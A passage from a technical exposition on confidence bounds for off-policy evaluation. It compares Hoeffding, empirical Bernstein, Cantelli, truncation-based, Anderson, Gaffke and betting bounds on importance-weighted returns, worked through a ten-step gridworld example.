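The standard deviation now sets the size of the main penalty, which shrinks like 1/√n. The range appears only in the last term, divided by n. Because ln(20)/3 is almost exactly 1, that term is about b/n, the most that one trajectory can add to the average. In the example, the range term is about 0.11, the main penalty is 0.33, and the lower bound is 0.36.

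This figure is out of reach in practice, because the true variance of X is unknown.

### Replacing the variance by the sample variance

Maurer and Pontil's Theorem 11 removes this obstacle. With V for the sample variance, it gives

μ ≥ X̄ − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

This is the empirical Bernstein bound. The original theorem gives an upper bound on the mean of variables between 0 and 1. Thomas and colleagues turn it into a lower bound by applying it to 1 − X/b, which has the same variance as X/b.

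Although a sample can understate the variance, the range limits how much variance it can hide. Maurer and Pontil look at what happens to V when one observation changes. No single change can lower nV by more than b², and the squares of the n possible reductions add up to at most about b² times nV itself. A quantity with this property cannot fall far below its mean, and it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ

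σ ≤ √V + b √( 2 ln(1/δ) / (n − 1) )

The constants in Theorem 11 come from inserting this into Bernstein's inequality. Either statement can fail, so each gets an error allowance of δ/2, and ln(1/δ) becomes ln(2/δ). The margin on σ, multiplied by √(2 ln(2/δ)/n), adds roughly 2b ln(2/δ)/n to the penalty. The range term in Bernstein's inequality adds b ln(2/δ)/(3n), which brings the coefficient to 2 + 1/3 = 7/3.

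*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* describes the overall loss from estimating the variance as relatively small, which is true when the standard deviation is a sizeable part of the range but false for most weighted returns. In the ten-step example, the margin on σ is 9.4, more than twice the sample standard deviation of 4.3. The range term grows from 0.11 to 0.95, which brings the total penalty to 1.32 and reduces the lower bound from 0.36 to −0.52.

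Any formula that computes its penalty only from V, b and n must include a term of this kind. Suppose a variable equals 110 almost always and 0 with a probability just under 0.003. In about 5% of samples, all 1,000 draws are 110. The sample variance is then zero but the average is 0.33 too high, so the penalty must be at least 0.33 even when V = 0. A weighted return cannot behave like this, because its mean is at most 1. Samples that understate its variance usually also have too low an average, which does not invalidate a lower bound. The empirical Bernstein bound therefore has a larger penalty so that it also holds for distributions that importance weighting cannot produce.

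A relative of the bound avoids the cost by using the fact that X is never negative. For any y ≥ 0, exp(y − y²/2) is at most 1 + y. Setting y = λX and repeating the argument with Markov's inequality gives

μ ≥ X̄ − (λ/2) × (average of X²) − ln(1/δ) / (λn)

The range no longer appears in the bound, which is a special case of what the textbook calls the unexpected Bernstein inequality. The analyst must choose λ without looking at the data, for example by using the second moment of the weights as a guess for that of X. In the ten-step example, this gives λ = 0.0166 and a lower bound of 0.46. Halving or doubling λ still gives a bound of at least 0.36. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) obtains another Bernstein-type bound without a range term by loosening one of the betting bounds in a later section.

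### Cantelli's inequality and weights without a ceiling

Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities both require a finite b. Metelli and colleagues point out that this is restrictive for normally distributed actions, because it rules out any evaluation policy with a larger standard deviation than the behaviour policy's. Even when only the policies' means differ, the expected value of exp(λ × weight) is infinite for every positive λ, so the proofs above fail at the third step.

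A square grows more slowly than an exponential, so its mean can be finite when the exponential's is not. Write v for the variance of X̄. For any t > 0, Markov's inequality applied to (X̄ − μ + t)² shows that the probability of an excess of ε or more is at most (v + t²)/(ε + t)². The best choice is t = v/ε, which gives Cantelli's inequality:

Pr(X̄ − μ ≥ ε) ≤ v / (v + ε²)

For returns between 0 and 1, v is at most d₂/n, where d₂ is again the second moment of the weight. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ leads to the bound that Metelli and colleagues prove:

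μ ≥ X̄ − √( (1 − δ) d₂ / (δn) )

In the example d₂ is 21.6, the penalty is √(0.95 × 21.6/50) = 0.64, and the lower bound is 0.16.

This bound loosens quickly as δ shrinks, because it multiplies the standard deviation by √((1 − δ)/δ), which is 4.4 at δ = 0.05 and 31.6 at δ = 0.001. The corresponding factor in Bernstein's inequality, √(2 ln(1/δ)), only rises from 2.4 to 3.7. At δ = 0.005, the level for each of ten candidates under the union bound, the Cantelli penalty in the example is 2.08, slightly more than the empirical Bernstein penalty of 2.01. At δ = 0.05, empirical Bernstein becomes tighter than Cantelli after about 12,000 trajectories.

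The bound is rigorous only if d₂ is known or overestimated. In the ten-step example the policies alone determine d₂, but in most problems it also depends on which states the behaviour policy visits, which depends on the unknown environment. The largest one-step second moment in any state, raised to the power L, is a safe substitute for d₂ but may be far too large. Metelli and colleagues use the bound mainly as an objective for finding better policies. One version of their algorithm estimates d₂ from the same trajectories, which makes the bound approximate. The other version draws the policy's parameters from a known distribution at the start of each episode and reweights those draws instead of the actions, so it can calculate d₂ exactly.

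### The bounds side by side

The table applies each bound to the idealised sample of 1,000 trajectories at δ = 0.05. The last column assumes the average stays at 0.8 as the sample grows.

| Bound | Required besides the data | Lower bound | Trajectories needed to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Range | −3.46 | 201,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Range | −0.52 | 6,200 |
| Markov | Nothing | 0.04 | Never reaches it |
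| Cantelli | Second moment of the weights | 0.16 | 4,600 |
| kl inequality | Range | 0.28 | 4,300 |
| Bernstein | Range and true variance | 0.36 | 1,900 |
| Unexpected Bernstein | A λ fixed in advance | 0.46 | 1,300 |

None of these bounds reaches the baseline with 1,000 trajectories. Markov's inequality gives a tighter bound here than either Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein, which shows how much a large range loosens them.

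The differences grow with the number of steps. Hoeffding's penalty is proportional to b/√n, so the number of trajectories it requires is proportional to b², which grows by a factor of 1.6² = 2.56 with every step. The range term of empirical Bernstein is proportional to b/n, so the number it requires grows by a factor of about 1.6 per step. The number Cantelli requires is proportional to d₂ and grows by a factor of 1.36. If the example ran for 20 steps, Hoeffding's bound would need about 340 million trajectories to rise above zero, empirical Bernstein about 158,000, and Cantelli about 14,000.

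Thomas and colleagues report the same effect in their mountain-car task. With 100,000 trajectories, Hoeffding's 95% lower bound was −5,831,000 and empirical Bernstein's was −129,703. Empirical Bernstein's penalty is 45 times smaller at this sample size because it has b/n in place of b/√n and different constants. But the range is over a billion, so even with the smaller penalty the bound is useless.

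### When empirical Bernstein is worse than Hoeffding

With few trajectories, empirical Bernstein is looser than Hoeffding because its range term has a larger constant, which dividing by n − 1 does not yet offset. At δ = 0.05, the range term alone is 8.6b/(n − 1), while Hoeffding's whole penalty is 1.22b/√n. Empirical Bernstein is therefore looser with fewer than 52 trajectories, even if the sample variance is zero. In the ten-step example, it becomes tighter at 62 trajectories, but both bounds need far more than that to be informative.

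A large variance can also favour Hoeffding. At δ = 0.05, empirical Bernstein is not tighter at any sample size if the standard deviation is more than about 45% of the range. Weighted returns with a large range stay below this threshold. Since X is at most b, X² is at most bX, so the second moment of X is at most bμ and the standard deviation is at most √b. For b = 110, that is less than 10% of the range.

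Unequal ranges are a more practical concern. They arise when several behaviour policies gathered the data, because each has its own largest weight. Hoeffding's inequality accepts a separate range bᵢ for every trajectory, and its penalty becomes

√( ln(1/δ) × Σ bᵢ² / (2n²) )

Theorem 11 requires a common range, so the widest one applies to every trajectory. Thomas illustrates this with 100 variables, one with a range of 100 and the others with a range of 0.1. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's penalty is 1.2 and the range term of empirical Bernstein is 8.7. The thesis gives about 0.01 for Hoeffding because it divides by n one time too many. It also gives δ as 0.5, although 8.7 is the value for δ = 0.05. With the corrected figures, Hoeffding is still better, by a factor of seven rather than several hundred.

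A penalty of 1.2 makes the bound useless for a performance between 0 and 1, so the analyst would do better to discard the one trajectory with the wide range. The other 99 have the same mean, and using only them reduces Hoeffding's penalty to 0.012 and the range term of empirical Bernstein to 0.009. Discarding it is legitimate as long as the decision depends only on the policies and not on the observed return. As Thomas notes, dividing each weighted return by its own range does not solve the problem by itself, because the resulting bound applies to the mean of the rescaled values, not to the performance.

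### Empirical Bernstein in recent certification work

Empirical Bernstein works much better in problems with a single decision, where the weight is one ratio rather than a product of many. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) studies routers, policies that choose a language model to answer each request. An operator wants evidence from old logs that, say, at least 95% of requests would stay within a cost budget under a new router. The paper weights every logged request that went over budget and uses Maurer and Pontil's inequality to bound from above the share of such requests under the new router.

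They also prove that, in the worst case, any valid method needs a number of logged requests at least proportional to the largest weight. Their proof uses a family of problems where the old policy takes each relevant action with probability 1/W, which makes the largest weight W. Empirical Bernstein achieves this linear rate up to a constant factor, so it avoids the b² dependence in Hoeffding's bound.

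Their experiments on RouterBench, a set of 36,481 prompts with recorded answers from five models, roughly follow this rule. The experiments used 32 candidate routers and a 95% requirement. When the old policy chose uniformly among the models, so that W = 5, empirical Bernstein needed about 1,900 logged requests to certify a router in 90% of repetitions. At W = 25, it needed 8,600. A betting bound needed somewhat fewer requests, 1,500 at W = 5 and 6,900 at W = 25.

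The choice of quantity to average mattered much more than the choice of inequality. At W = 5, the same empirical Bernstein inequality needed 26,700 requests to lower-bound the share of requests within the budget. The second moment of a weighted event is at most W times the event's probability, so the rare failures have a much smaller variance than the common successes. A variance-based bound is useful only when the averaged quantity has a small variance. These results cover one decision per request and do not extend to weights that multiply over a trajectory.

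Someone who controls the sampling can also limit the range. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, estimate how often a control system fails, using simulations that concentrate on dangerous starting conditions. They draw a share 1 − α of the starting conditions from their ordinary distribution, which guarantees that no weight exceeds 1/(1 − α). In a test with adaptive cruise control, their empirical Bernstein bound approached the true failure probability at a rate close to 1/n, compared with about 1/√n for a standard bound without importance sampling. The equivalent for policies would be to run the evaluation policy in a share of the trajectories. If that share were 10%, no weight could exceed 10, however long the trajectories, but this requires running the untested policy.

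Others estimate the range from the data. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) uses Maurer and Pontil's inequality for an upper bound on the risk in a selected group of patients. It suggests that in practice the largest observed weight, after trimming extreme values, can replace the true maximum, but the bound then loses its exact guarantee. In the ten-step example, an analyst who did this with a data set containing no perfect trajectory would set b to 25 or less instead of 110. This error is dangerous for an upper bound on risk, because a sample without the largest weights makes both the average and the penalty too small, and the bound may fall below the true risk.

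*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) likewise replaces the largest weight and the second moment with quantities computed from the data, but it proves bounds that hold with this replacement.

All the bounds in this section hold for a sample size fixed in advance. An analyst who recomputes the bound after every new trajectory and stops as soon as it passes the baseline has many chances to make a mistake, so the error rate can exceed δ. *The Certification Exponent* (2026) therefore uses betting, which permits stopping once the evidence is sufficient. For a fixed data set, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* presents empirical Bernstein as the representative method, but first truncates the weighted returns at a threshold. Truncation replaces the range b with a much smaller number.

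## Thomas's bound: cutting returns off at a threshold

Thomas and colleagues built their 2015 bound on truncation, which replaces every weighted return above a threshold c with c. Truncation cannot raise the mean, so a lower confidence bound on the mean of the truncated returns is also a lower confidence bound on the policy's performance. The truncated returns lie between 0 and c, so c replaces the range b in the penalty of the empirical Bernstein bound. In the ten-step example, a threshold of 5.5 lowers the mean from 0.8 to 0.51 but raises the bound from −0.52 to 0.355.

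### Why there is no matching upper bound

Truncation doesn't help with an upper bound, because the truncated mean may be far below the true one. No other method can give a useful upper bound either without some limit on the tail. Suppose a method gave a valid 95% upper bound on the mean of every non-negative variable from 1,000 observations. Take any such variable and change it so that it takes the value 10⁹ with probability one in a million. The mean rises by about 1,000, but 99.9% of data sets contain none of the new values and look exactly as before. To be valid for the changed variable, the bound must be at least 1,000 about 95% of the time, even on data from the original variable. The same argument works for any larger number in place of 10⁹, so the bound must be infinite about 95% of the time.

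Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved a more general result in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Chen (2023) restates it for variables whose mean could be any real number in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. If a confidence interval always has a finite lower end for even one distribution, then for some other distributions it almost never contains the mean. For non-negative variables, only the upper end has this problem, because a rare value missing from the sample can only raise the mean.

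According to *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026), no interval of finite length exists if we know only that the variance is finite and nothing about its size. Romano and Wolf (2000) avoid the problem by assuming that the variable lies in a known bounded range. Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, use a weaker condition. An event of probability p is typically missing from a sample of size 1/p, and they require that event's contribution to the mean to be at most a fixed multiple of the standard error at that sample size. Their method needs this multiple as an input. In the ten-step example, it would have to be at least 1.3 to cover the perfect trajectory and at least 6.3 to cover all trajectories with eight or more right moves.

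### Upper bounds from flipped returns

Returns never exceed 1 before weighting, and Thomas's thesis uses this limit to obtain upper bounds on performance. It replaces each return G with 1 − G before weighting, so the mean of weight × (1 − G) is one minus the performance. These flipped values are non-negative, so truncation gives a valid lower bound on their mean, and subtracting that bound from 1 gives an upper bound on the performance.

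The returns must be flipped before they are weighted. Flipping after weighting would give b − X, which is close to b for nearly every trajectory. A threshold far below b would then truncate almost all of the data and make the upper bound useless. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, describe the same step as switching the tail. They subtract the largest possible return before weighting and add it back at the end, which moves the long tail from the upper side to the lower side. A two-sided interval therefore needs two sets of weighted values.

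In the ten-step example, the upper bound is surprisingly tight. The perfect trajectory has the largest weight, but its flipped return is 0, so the largest flipped value is 2.75, from trajectories with nine right moves. With a threshold of 1.37, the lower bound on the flipped mean is 0.147, so the upper bound on the performance is 0.853.

Bounding the mean of the flipped values from above also gives a lower bound on the performance. Truncation isn't valid for an upper bound, so the analyst needs the range of the flipped values. With the true range of 2.75, empirical Bernstein would give a lower bound of 0.74, far better than 0.355. But using that range requires knowing in advance that the trajectories with the largest weights have nearly perfect returns. Without that knowledge, the analyst has to use 109.95 again, and the bound falls to −0.18.

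### The theorem and its proof

The theorem allows a separate threshold for every trajectory. Let X₁, …, X_n be independent and non-negative, each with mean at most μ. Fix positive thresholds c₁, …, c_n before seeing the data, and write

Zᵢ = min(Xᵢ, cᵢ) / cᵢ and H = n / (1/c₁ + … + 1/c_n)

H is the harmonic mean of the thresholds. If Z̄ is the average of the Zᵢ and V is their sample variance, then with probability at least 1 − δ

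μ ≥ H × [ Z̄ − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) ]

The proof has four steps.

1. Truncate. Since min(Xᵢ, cᵢ) is never larger than Xᵢ, its mean is at most μ.
2. Divide by the threshold. Each Zᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and has a mean of at most μ/cᵢ. Averaging over i shows that the mean of Z̄ is at most μ/H.
3. Apply the inequality of Maurer and Pontil to the variables 1 − Zᵢ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean of Z̄ is at least the expression in square brackets.
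4. Undo the scaling. Steps 2 and 3 together show that μ/H is at least the expression in square brackets, and multiplying by H gives the theorem.

If every trajectory has the same threshold c, H equals c, and the theorem becomes the empirical Bernstein bound for truncated returns with range c. Thomas and colleagues state the theorem for bounded variables, but the proof never uses an upper bound on Xᵢ. The theorem therefore also holds for continuous actions, where the weights may be unbounded and have infinite variance. The support condition is also unnecessary, because the theorem only requires each mean to be at most μ.

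### Data from several behaviour policies

When several behaviour policies gathered the data, each trajectory gets a weight based on the policy that produced it. The weighted returns all have the same mean μ but can have very different tails. Because the mean is shared, step 2 can bound every rescaled mean above by μ/cᵢ, and step 4 can then undo the scaling.

The theorem in effect weights each trajectory by 1/cᵢ. In Thomas's example of 100 variables with unequal ranges, setting each threshold equal to its variable's range gives H = 0.101 and reduces the range term from 8.7 to 0.009.

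Separate thresholds don't guarantee that extra data will help, though. Suppose an analyst with the usual 1,000 trajectories of the ten-step example also has 100 runs of the evaluation policy, whose weights are all 1. A common threshold of 5.5 gives a bound of 0.40. A threshold of 1 for the new runs and 5.5 for the old ones raises it to 0.49, but the new runs alone would give 0.68. Including the old trajectories lowers the bound because they have 65% of the total weight in the average and their truncated mean is only 0.51. The rescaled values from the two groups also have different means, which increases the sample variance. The analyst would do better to leave out the old trajectories, again making that choice without looking at their returns.

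Thomas and colleagues use a single threshold in practice, because it is much easier to tune one number than n of them.

### From a baseline to a confidence level

The bound turns a confidence level into a performance level, and the analyst can also go the other way. Given a baseline μ₀, a common threshold c, and the mean m and sample variance V of the truncated returns, let z be the positive solution of

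[7c / (3(n − 1))] z² + √(2V/n) z = m − μ₀

The confidence that the performance is at least μ₀ is then 1 − 2 exp(−z²), or zero if this is negative or no positive solution exists. The equation comes from setting the lower bound equal to μ₀ and writing z² for ln(2/δ). Here δ is a p-value for the hypothesis that the policy performs worse than the baseline, not the probability that it does.

In the ten-step example with c = 5.5, the confidence is 99.4% for a baseline of 0.3 and zero for a baseline of 0.5. Raising c to 24.7 lowers the confidence to 93% for the 0.3 baseline but raises it to 46% for the 0.5 baseline. A high baseline requires a higher threshold because the bound can never exceed the truncated mean.

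### The trade-off between range and lost mean

Raising the threshold keeps more of the mean but increases both penalties. The table shows the bound at different thresholds for the idealised sample of 1,000 trajectories.

| Threshold c | Truncated mean | Variance penalty | Range penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.201 |
| 4 | 0.428 | 0.080 | 0.034 | 0.313 |
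| 5.5 | 0.510 | 0.108 | 0.047 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 0.558 | 0.130 | 0.086 | 0.343 |
| 24.7 | 0.717 | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.267 |
| 50 | 0.741 | 0.263 | 0.431 | 0.047 |
| 109.95 | 0.800 | 0.371 | 0.947 | −0.519 |

The best threshold is 5.5, the weighted return of a trajectory with eight right moves. At this threshold, the bound is almost equal to the one from Bernstein's inequality with the true variance. It is higher than the kl inequality's bound of 0.28 but below the baseline of 0.5.

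Truncation causes about two thirds of the remaining gap between 0.355 and 0.8 by lowering the mean. In Thomas's gridworld, any practical threshold removes the half of the mean that comes from a single, almost impossible trajectory. Truncation makes the bound independent of the largest possible weight, but it can't make up for trajectories that never appear in the data. Thomas and colleagues say in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that the method tends to be overly conservative because it makes no simplifying assumptions.

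Thomas plots the bound against the threshold c for samples of 2 to 32,768 draws from a gamma distribution, which is skewed with a long upper tail. The best threshold changes with the sample size. With few draws, the bound falls sharply when c is too high, and more steeply than when c is too low.

### How the best threshold grows with the sample

If X has a finite second moment M₂, the threshold should grow at most in proportion to √n. To see why, start with the lost mean. Since (x − 2c)² is never negative, x − c is at most x²/(4c), so truncation at c lowers the mean by at most M₂/(4c). The range penalty is about 7c ln(2/δ)/(3n). The sum of the two is smallest at

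c = √( 3 M₂ n / (28 ln(2/δ)) )

At this threshold both terms shrink like 1/√n. The variance penalty does too, because truncation never increases the second moment. The bound is then typically within about 2.9 √(M₂ ln(2/δ)/n) of the true mean, whatever the range. *Bandits with heavy tail*, a 2012 paper on choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, uses a threshold of the same order. When the variance is infinite and only the moment of order 1 + ε is finite, its threshold grows like n^(1/(1+ε)), faster than √n.

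In the ten-step example the formula gives 23.7, about four times the best threshold of 5.5. It overshoots because it holds the variance penalty fixed, although a lower threshold reduces that penalty. At δ = 0.05, a small increase in c raises the average by the increase times the share of values above c, and raises the range penalty by the increase times 8.6/(n − 1). Raising the threshold is therefore worthwhile only if at least nine values lie above it. The idealised sample has 10.7 values above 5.5, so without the variance penalty it would be worth raising the threshold further, to 24.7, which is close to the formula's answer.

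Under the same rule, the threshold c for a power-law tail with index k must grow like n^k to keep the number of values above it constant. When the variance is finite, k is below 1/2, so c grows more slowly than √n.

In the example, X takes only a few distinct values, so the best threshold jumps as the sample grows. It is 5.5 for samples of about 360 to 1,170 trajectories and 24.7 for about 1,800 to 11,300. From about 18,000 trajectories, it equals the range, so truncation no longer helps. With the threshold fixed at 5.5, the bound would never exceed 0.51, however large the sample. With the best threshold at each sample size, the bound reaches the baseline of 0.5 at about 2,800 trajectories, compared with 6,200 for plain empirical Bernstein.

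### Choosing the threshold without the test data

The analyst can't use the same data to choose the threshold and compute the bound. Thomas explains that if a threshold depends on other trajectories, the Zᵢ are no longer independent, so Maurer and Pontil's inequality doesn't apply. If cᵢ depends on Xᵢ itself, the proof fails because the mean of Zᵢ can exceed μ/cᵢ. Trying many thresholds and reporting the highest bound is also a form of the selection problem that arises from testing many policies on the same data.

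To choose the threshold c, the analyst splits the trajectories into a small part for tuning and a large part for computing the bound. For each candidate c, they use the small part to estimate the mean and variance of the truncated returns. They put these estimates into the formula for the bound, with n set to the size of the large part, and keep the c with the highest predicted bound. The search covers only thresholds of at least 1, because the true mean is at most 1. If there are several behaviour policies, the analyst splits each policy's trajectories in the same proportion.

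The two 2015 papers use 1/20 of the data for tuning, a share that worked well in preliminary experiments. The thesis uses 1/5, on the grounds that this is enough to tune c and wastes at most 20% of the data. Thomas and colleagues call their tuning scheme ad hoc, and the thesis leaves open how to decide when the tuning part is large enough.

In the ten-step example, using only 950 trajectories for the bound costs very little. With c = 5.5 the bound falls from 0.355 to 0.35, and with 800 trajectories it falls to 0.33. The greater risk is a poor threshold, because 50 trajectories contain very few large values. Suppose that the other 950 match the example's probabilities:

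| Most successful trajectories among the 50 | Share of data sets | Typical threshold | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None with eight or more right moves | 6% | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| Some with eight, none with nine or more | 52% | 5.5 | 0.35 |
| One with nine or more | 32% | about 15 | 0.31 |
| Two or more with nine or more | 10% | 24.7 | 0.25 |

A single lucky trajectory can therefore triple the threshold. With 200 tuning trajectories, the search returns 5.5 in about four out of five data sets. The two splits are nearly equal on average, at about 0.32 for 1/20 and 0.33 for 1/5. With much more data, a 1/20 share already contains plenty of large values and leaves more test data. A badly chosen threshold never invalidates the bound, since the theorem holds for any c chosen independently of the test data.

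An analyst could avoid splitting by fixing ten thresholds in advance, computing each bound at δ/10, and reporting the highest. This is valid by the union bound, but in the example it gives about 0.30, even if one of the thresholds is 5.5. Another option is to put the second moment of the weights into the formula for c, which requires no data when the policies determine that moment. This gives c = 25 and a bound of 0.26.

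*(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2023) also uses a separate sample to choose the threshold, but solves an equation instead of searching for the best predicted bound. It needs an upper confidence bound, so it assumes that the values beyond the threshold do not raise the mean. A lower bound requires the opposite assumption, that these values do not lower the mean, which is always true of non-negative returns. The truncated estimator in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) sets its threshold from a known limit on one of the variable's moments, so it is not entirely data-driven, as the paper notes. Thomas's bound needs no such limit, because the sample variance of the truncated returns measures their spread directly.

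### Setting large weights to zero

In the earlier *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), Bottou and colleagues set every weight at or above a limit R to zero and apply either a normal approximation or empirical Bernstein to what remains. They used this method to predict how changes to Bing's advertising system would affect clicks and revenue. They set R to the fifth largest weight in the data, but the theory requires choosing R before seeing the data, so the bound is approximate, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The error may well be harmless for a lower bound, since discarding the largest weights lowers the estimate, but there is no proof that the error rate stays below δ.

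Zeroing also loses more of the mean than truncation does. In the ten-step example the fifth largest weight is 27.5, so the method discards every trajectory with nine or ten right moves. The mean falls to 0.45, and empirical Bernstein with a range of 27.5 gives a lower bound of 0.12. Truncating the weighted returns at 27.5 gives a lower bound of 0.24. Zeroing depends only on the weight, so it also discards trajectories with a large weight and a small return, which do little harm to the bound. Thomas, who developed the truncated bound independently, says his method optimises the threshold in a more principled way and allows several behaviour policies. Smoother methods reduce large weights less than truncation does.

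The advertising paper, however, uses the discarded weights to put an upper limit on the performance. Weights average 1 under the support condition, so one minus the average of the remaining weights estimates how often the evaluation policy would produce the discarded trajectories. Their returns are between 0 and 1, so they can add at most that fraction to the performance. Flipping the returns and zeroing the weights gives the same upper limit. In the example, the evaluation policy would produce the discarded trajectories 38% of the time, so even with unlimited data the method could only place the performance between 0.45 and 0.83.

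Bottou and colleagues call this the inner interval, and they call the uncertainty from limited sample size the outer interval. More data of the same kind will narrow a wide outer interval. A wide inner interval means that the old policy rarely does what the new one would do, so the analyst should change how the data are gathered. In their experiment, with 22 million search pages, the inner interval grew sharply once the proposed settings fell outside the range that the randomised data covered.

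## Exact bounds from the whole sample: Anderson's inequality and betting

Truncation compares every weighted return with one threshold, and choosing that threshold uses up data. Other exact bounds need no threshold because they use all the observed values instead of only an average and a variance. The oldest, Anderson's inequality, dates from 1969 and does slightly worse than truncation in the ten-step example, but the newer ones do much better.

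### Anderson's band

The empirical distribution function, Fₙ(x), is the share of the sample at or below x. The true distribution function, F(x), is the probability that a new value is at or below x. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with the constant that Massart found in 1990, the two curves differ by at most

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

at every x simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ. So the sample gives a band of constant width that probably contains the whole true curve.

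Anderson's idea was to find the lowest mean that fits inside the band. The mean of a non-negative variable is the area between its distribution function and the line at height 1, so the lowest mean belongs to the highest curve in the band. That curve is Fₙ + ε, capped at 1. To construct it, take a slice of probability ε away from the largest observations and move it to zero. With the sample sorted as Z₁ ≤ … ≤ Zₙ and Z₀ = 0, the mean of what remains is

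Σ (Zᵢ₊₁ − Zᵢ) × max(0, 1 − i/n − ε), summed over i from 0 to n − 1

With 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.043. In the ten-step example, the slice contains the 43 largest weighted returns. These come from all the trajectories with nine or ten right moves and about 32 of the 44 with eight. Setting them to zero lowers the mean from 0.8 to 0.27. A lower bound uses only the upper edge of the band, so ln(1/δ) can replace ln(2/δ). The slice then shrinks to 39 trajectories and the bound rises to 0.30.

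The range b does not appear in the formula. At δ = 0.05, the slice always contains more than one observation, so the bound does not depend on the largest observed value either, although Thomas describes it as depending on that value instead of b. Replacing the perfect trajectory's 110 with a billion would leave the bound at 0.27.

The theorem requires identically distributed data because the band surrounds a single distribution function. Thomas therefore applies the inequality only to data from one behaviour policy.

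The bound is loose because the band has constant width. About 1.1% of the sample lies above 5.5, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, but the band allows an error of 4.3 points there. For light-tailed data, this makes the bound no better than simpler ones. With 1,000 unweighted runs of the evaluation policy, more than a tenth of the returns equal 1, so removing the top slice lowers the estimate by exactly ε. The one-sided version gives 0.76, the same as Hoeffding, while empirical Bernstein gives 0.78.

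More data also helps only slowly, because the slice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the share of values above the best truncation threshold shrinks roughly like 1/n. In the example, the one-sided Anderson bound needs about 19,500 trajectories to reach the baseline of 0.5, compared with 2,800 for truncation.

### Random weights in place of a band

The n observations divide the number line into n + 1 intervals, and the true distribution F puts some probability in each. For any continuous F, these probabilities behave like the lengths of the pieces we get by cutting a line of length 1 at n uniformly random points. If we knew the probabilities, we could move each one to the lower end of its interval, and the resulting mean could not exceed the true mean.

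We don't know them, but we can simulate them:

1. Draw n + 1 random numbers from an exponential distribution and divide each by their total.
2. Use one of the results as the weight of the value zero and the others as the weights of the n observations, and compute the weighted average.
3. Repeat many times, and report the value that a share δ of the averages fall below.

Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, proposed this bound as an upper bound for variables between 0 and 1. They found that 10,000 repetitions give a reasonable approximation at δ = 0.05. They later learned that the bound was equivalent to a test Gaffke had already proposed in *Three test statistics for a nonparametric one-sided hypothesis on the mean*, and it is now usually named after Gaffke.

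The third step is the hard one to justify. The simulation draws new gaps while holding the observed values fixed, but the real gaps depend on those values because both come from the same sample. Learned-Miller and Thomas could prove validity only for variables with two possible values, one of them at the end of the range. For other variables, they had simulations and a conjecture. They also sketched a proof that the bound is never looser than Anderson's. Both methods cover a share 1 − δ of the possible gaps, but Anderson's covers the same set for every sample, while Gaffke's leaves out the gaps that would give the observed sample its lowest averages.

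Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021) proved a related bound in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*. They rank all possible samples in advance. For each simulated set of gaps, they take the most pessimistic average over every sample that ranks level with or beyond the observed one. One version is never looser than Anderson's and is often much tighter, but it becomes identical to Anderson's when only one end of the range is known. It therefore offers little for weighted returns with an enormous b.

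The conjecture remained open until July 2026, when Vlassis and Thomas (2026) proved it for every sample size in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*. Their theorem assumes only that the variables are independent and non-negative. The variables need no upper limit, and they can have different distributions, so the data may come from several behaviour policies.

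If the weighted returns have different means, the bound applies to the largest mean, not to the average, as *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) points out. It is still a valid lower bound on the performance here, because no weighted return has a mean above the performance.

In the ten-step example, Gaffke's bound is about 0.62. It is the first exact bound so far to pass the baseline with 1,000 trajectories, and it is higher than the 0.58 from Student's t, which gives only an approximate bound. It would reach 0.5 with about 260 trajectories. The sample has only eleven distinct values, and *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) supplies Python and R packages for such data that take the values and their counts.

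*On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* proves that no other valid bound that ranks the possible samples in the same order is higher than Gaffke's for any sample. In *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) show that for bounded data the width of the two-sided interval approaches that of the normal approximation as n grows, and that the interval stays optimal when δ shrinks as the sample grows. It was the shortest interval in all their simulations. They also prove that it can be improved for some samples, but the improvements are too small to matter in typical applications.

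The efficiency result assumes a sample large enough for the average to settle down, which no realistic data set from Thomas's gridworld would be.

### Betting against a low mean

Betting gives similar bounds by a simpler argument. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed the method for bounded variables in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2024), but the lower bound requires only non-negative data.

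Suppose a sceptic says that the performance μ is at most m. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the sceptic, multiplying the wealth after each trajectory by

1 + λ(X − m)

where λ is between 0 and 1/m. The gambler gains when X is above m and loses when it is below. The proof of validity is short.

1. X is never negative, so each factor is at least 1 − λm, which is not negative either.
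2. If the sceptic is right, each factor has mean 1 + λ(μ − m), which is at most 1.
3. The trajectories are independent, so the final wealth also has mean at most 1.
4. By Markov's inequality, the final wealth reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ.

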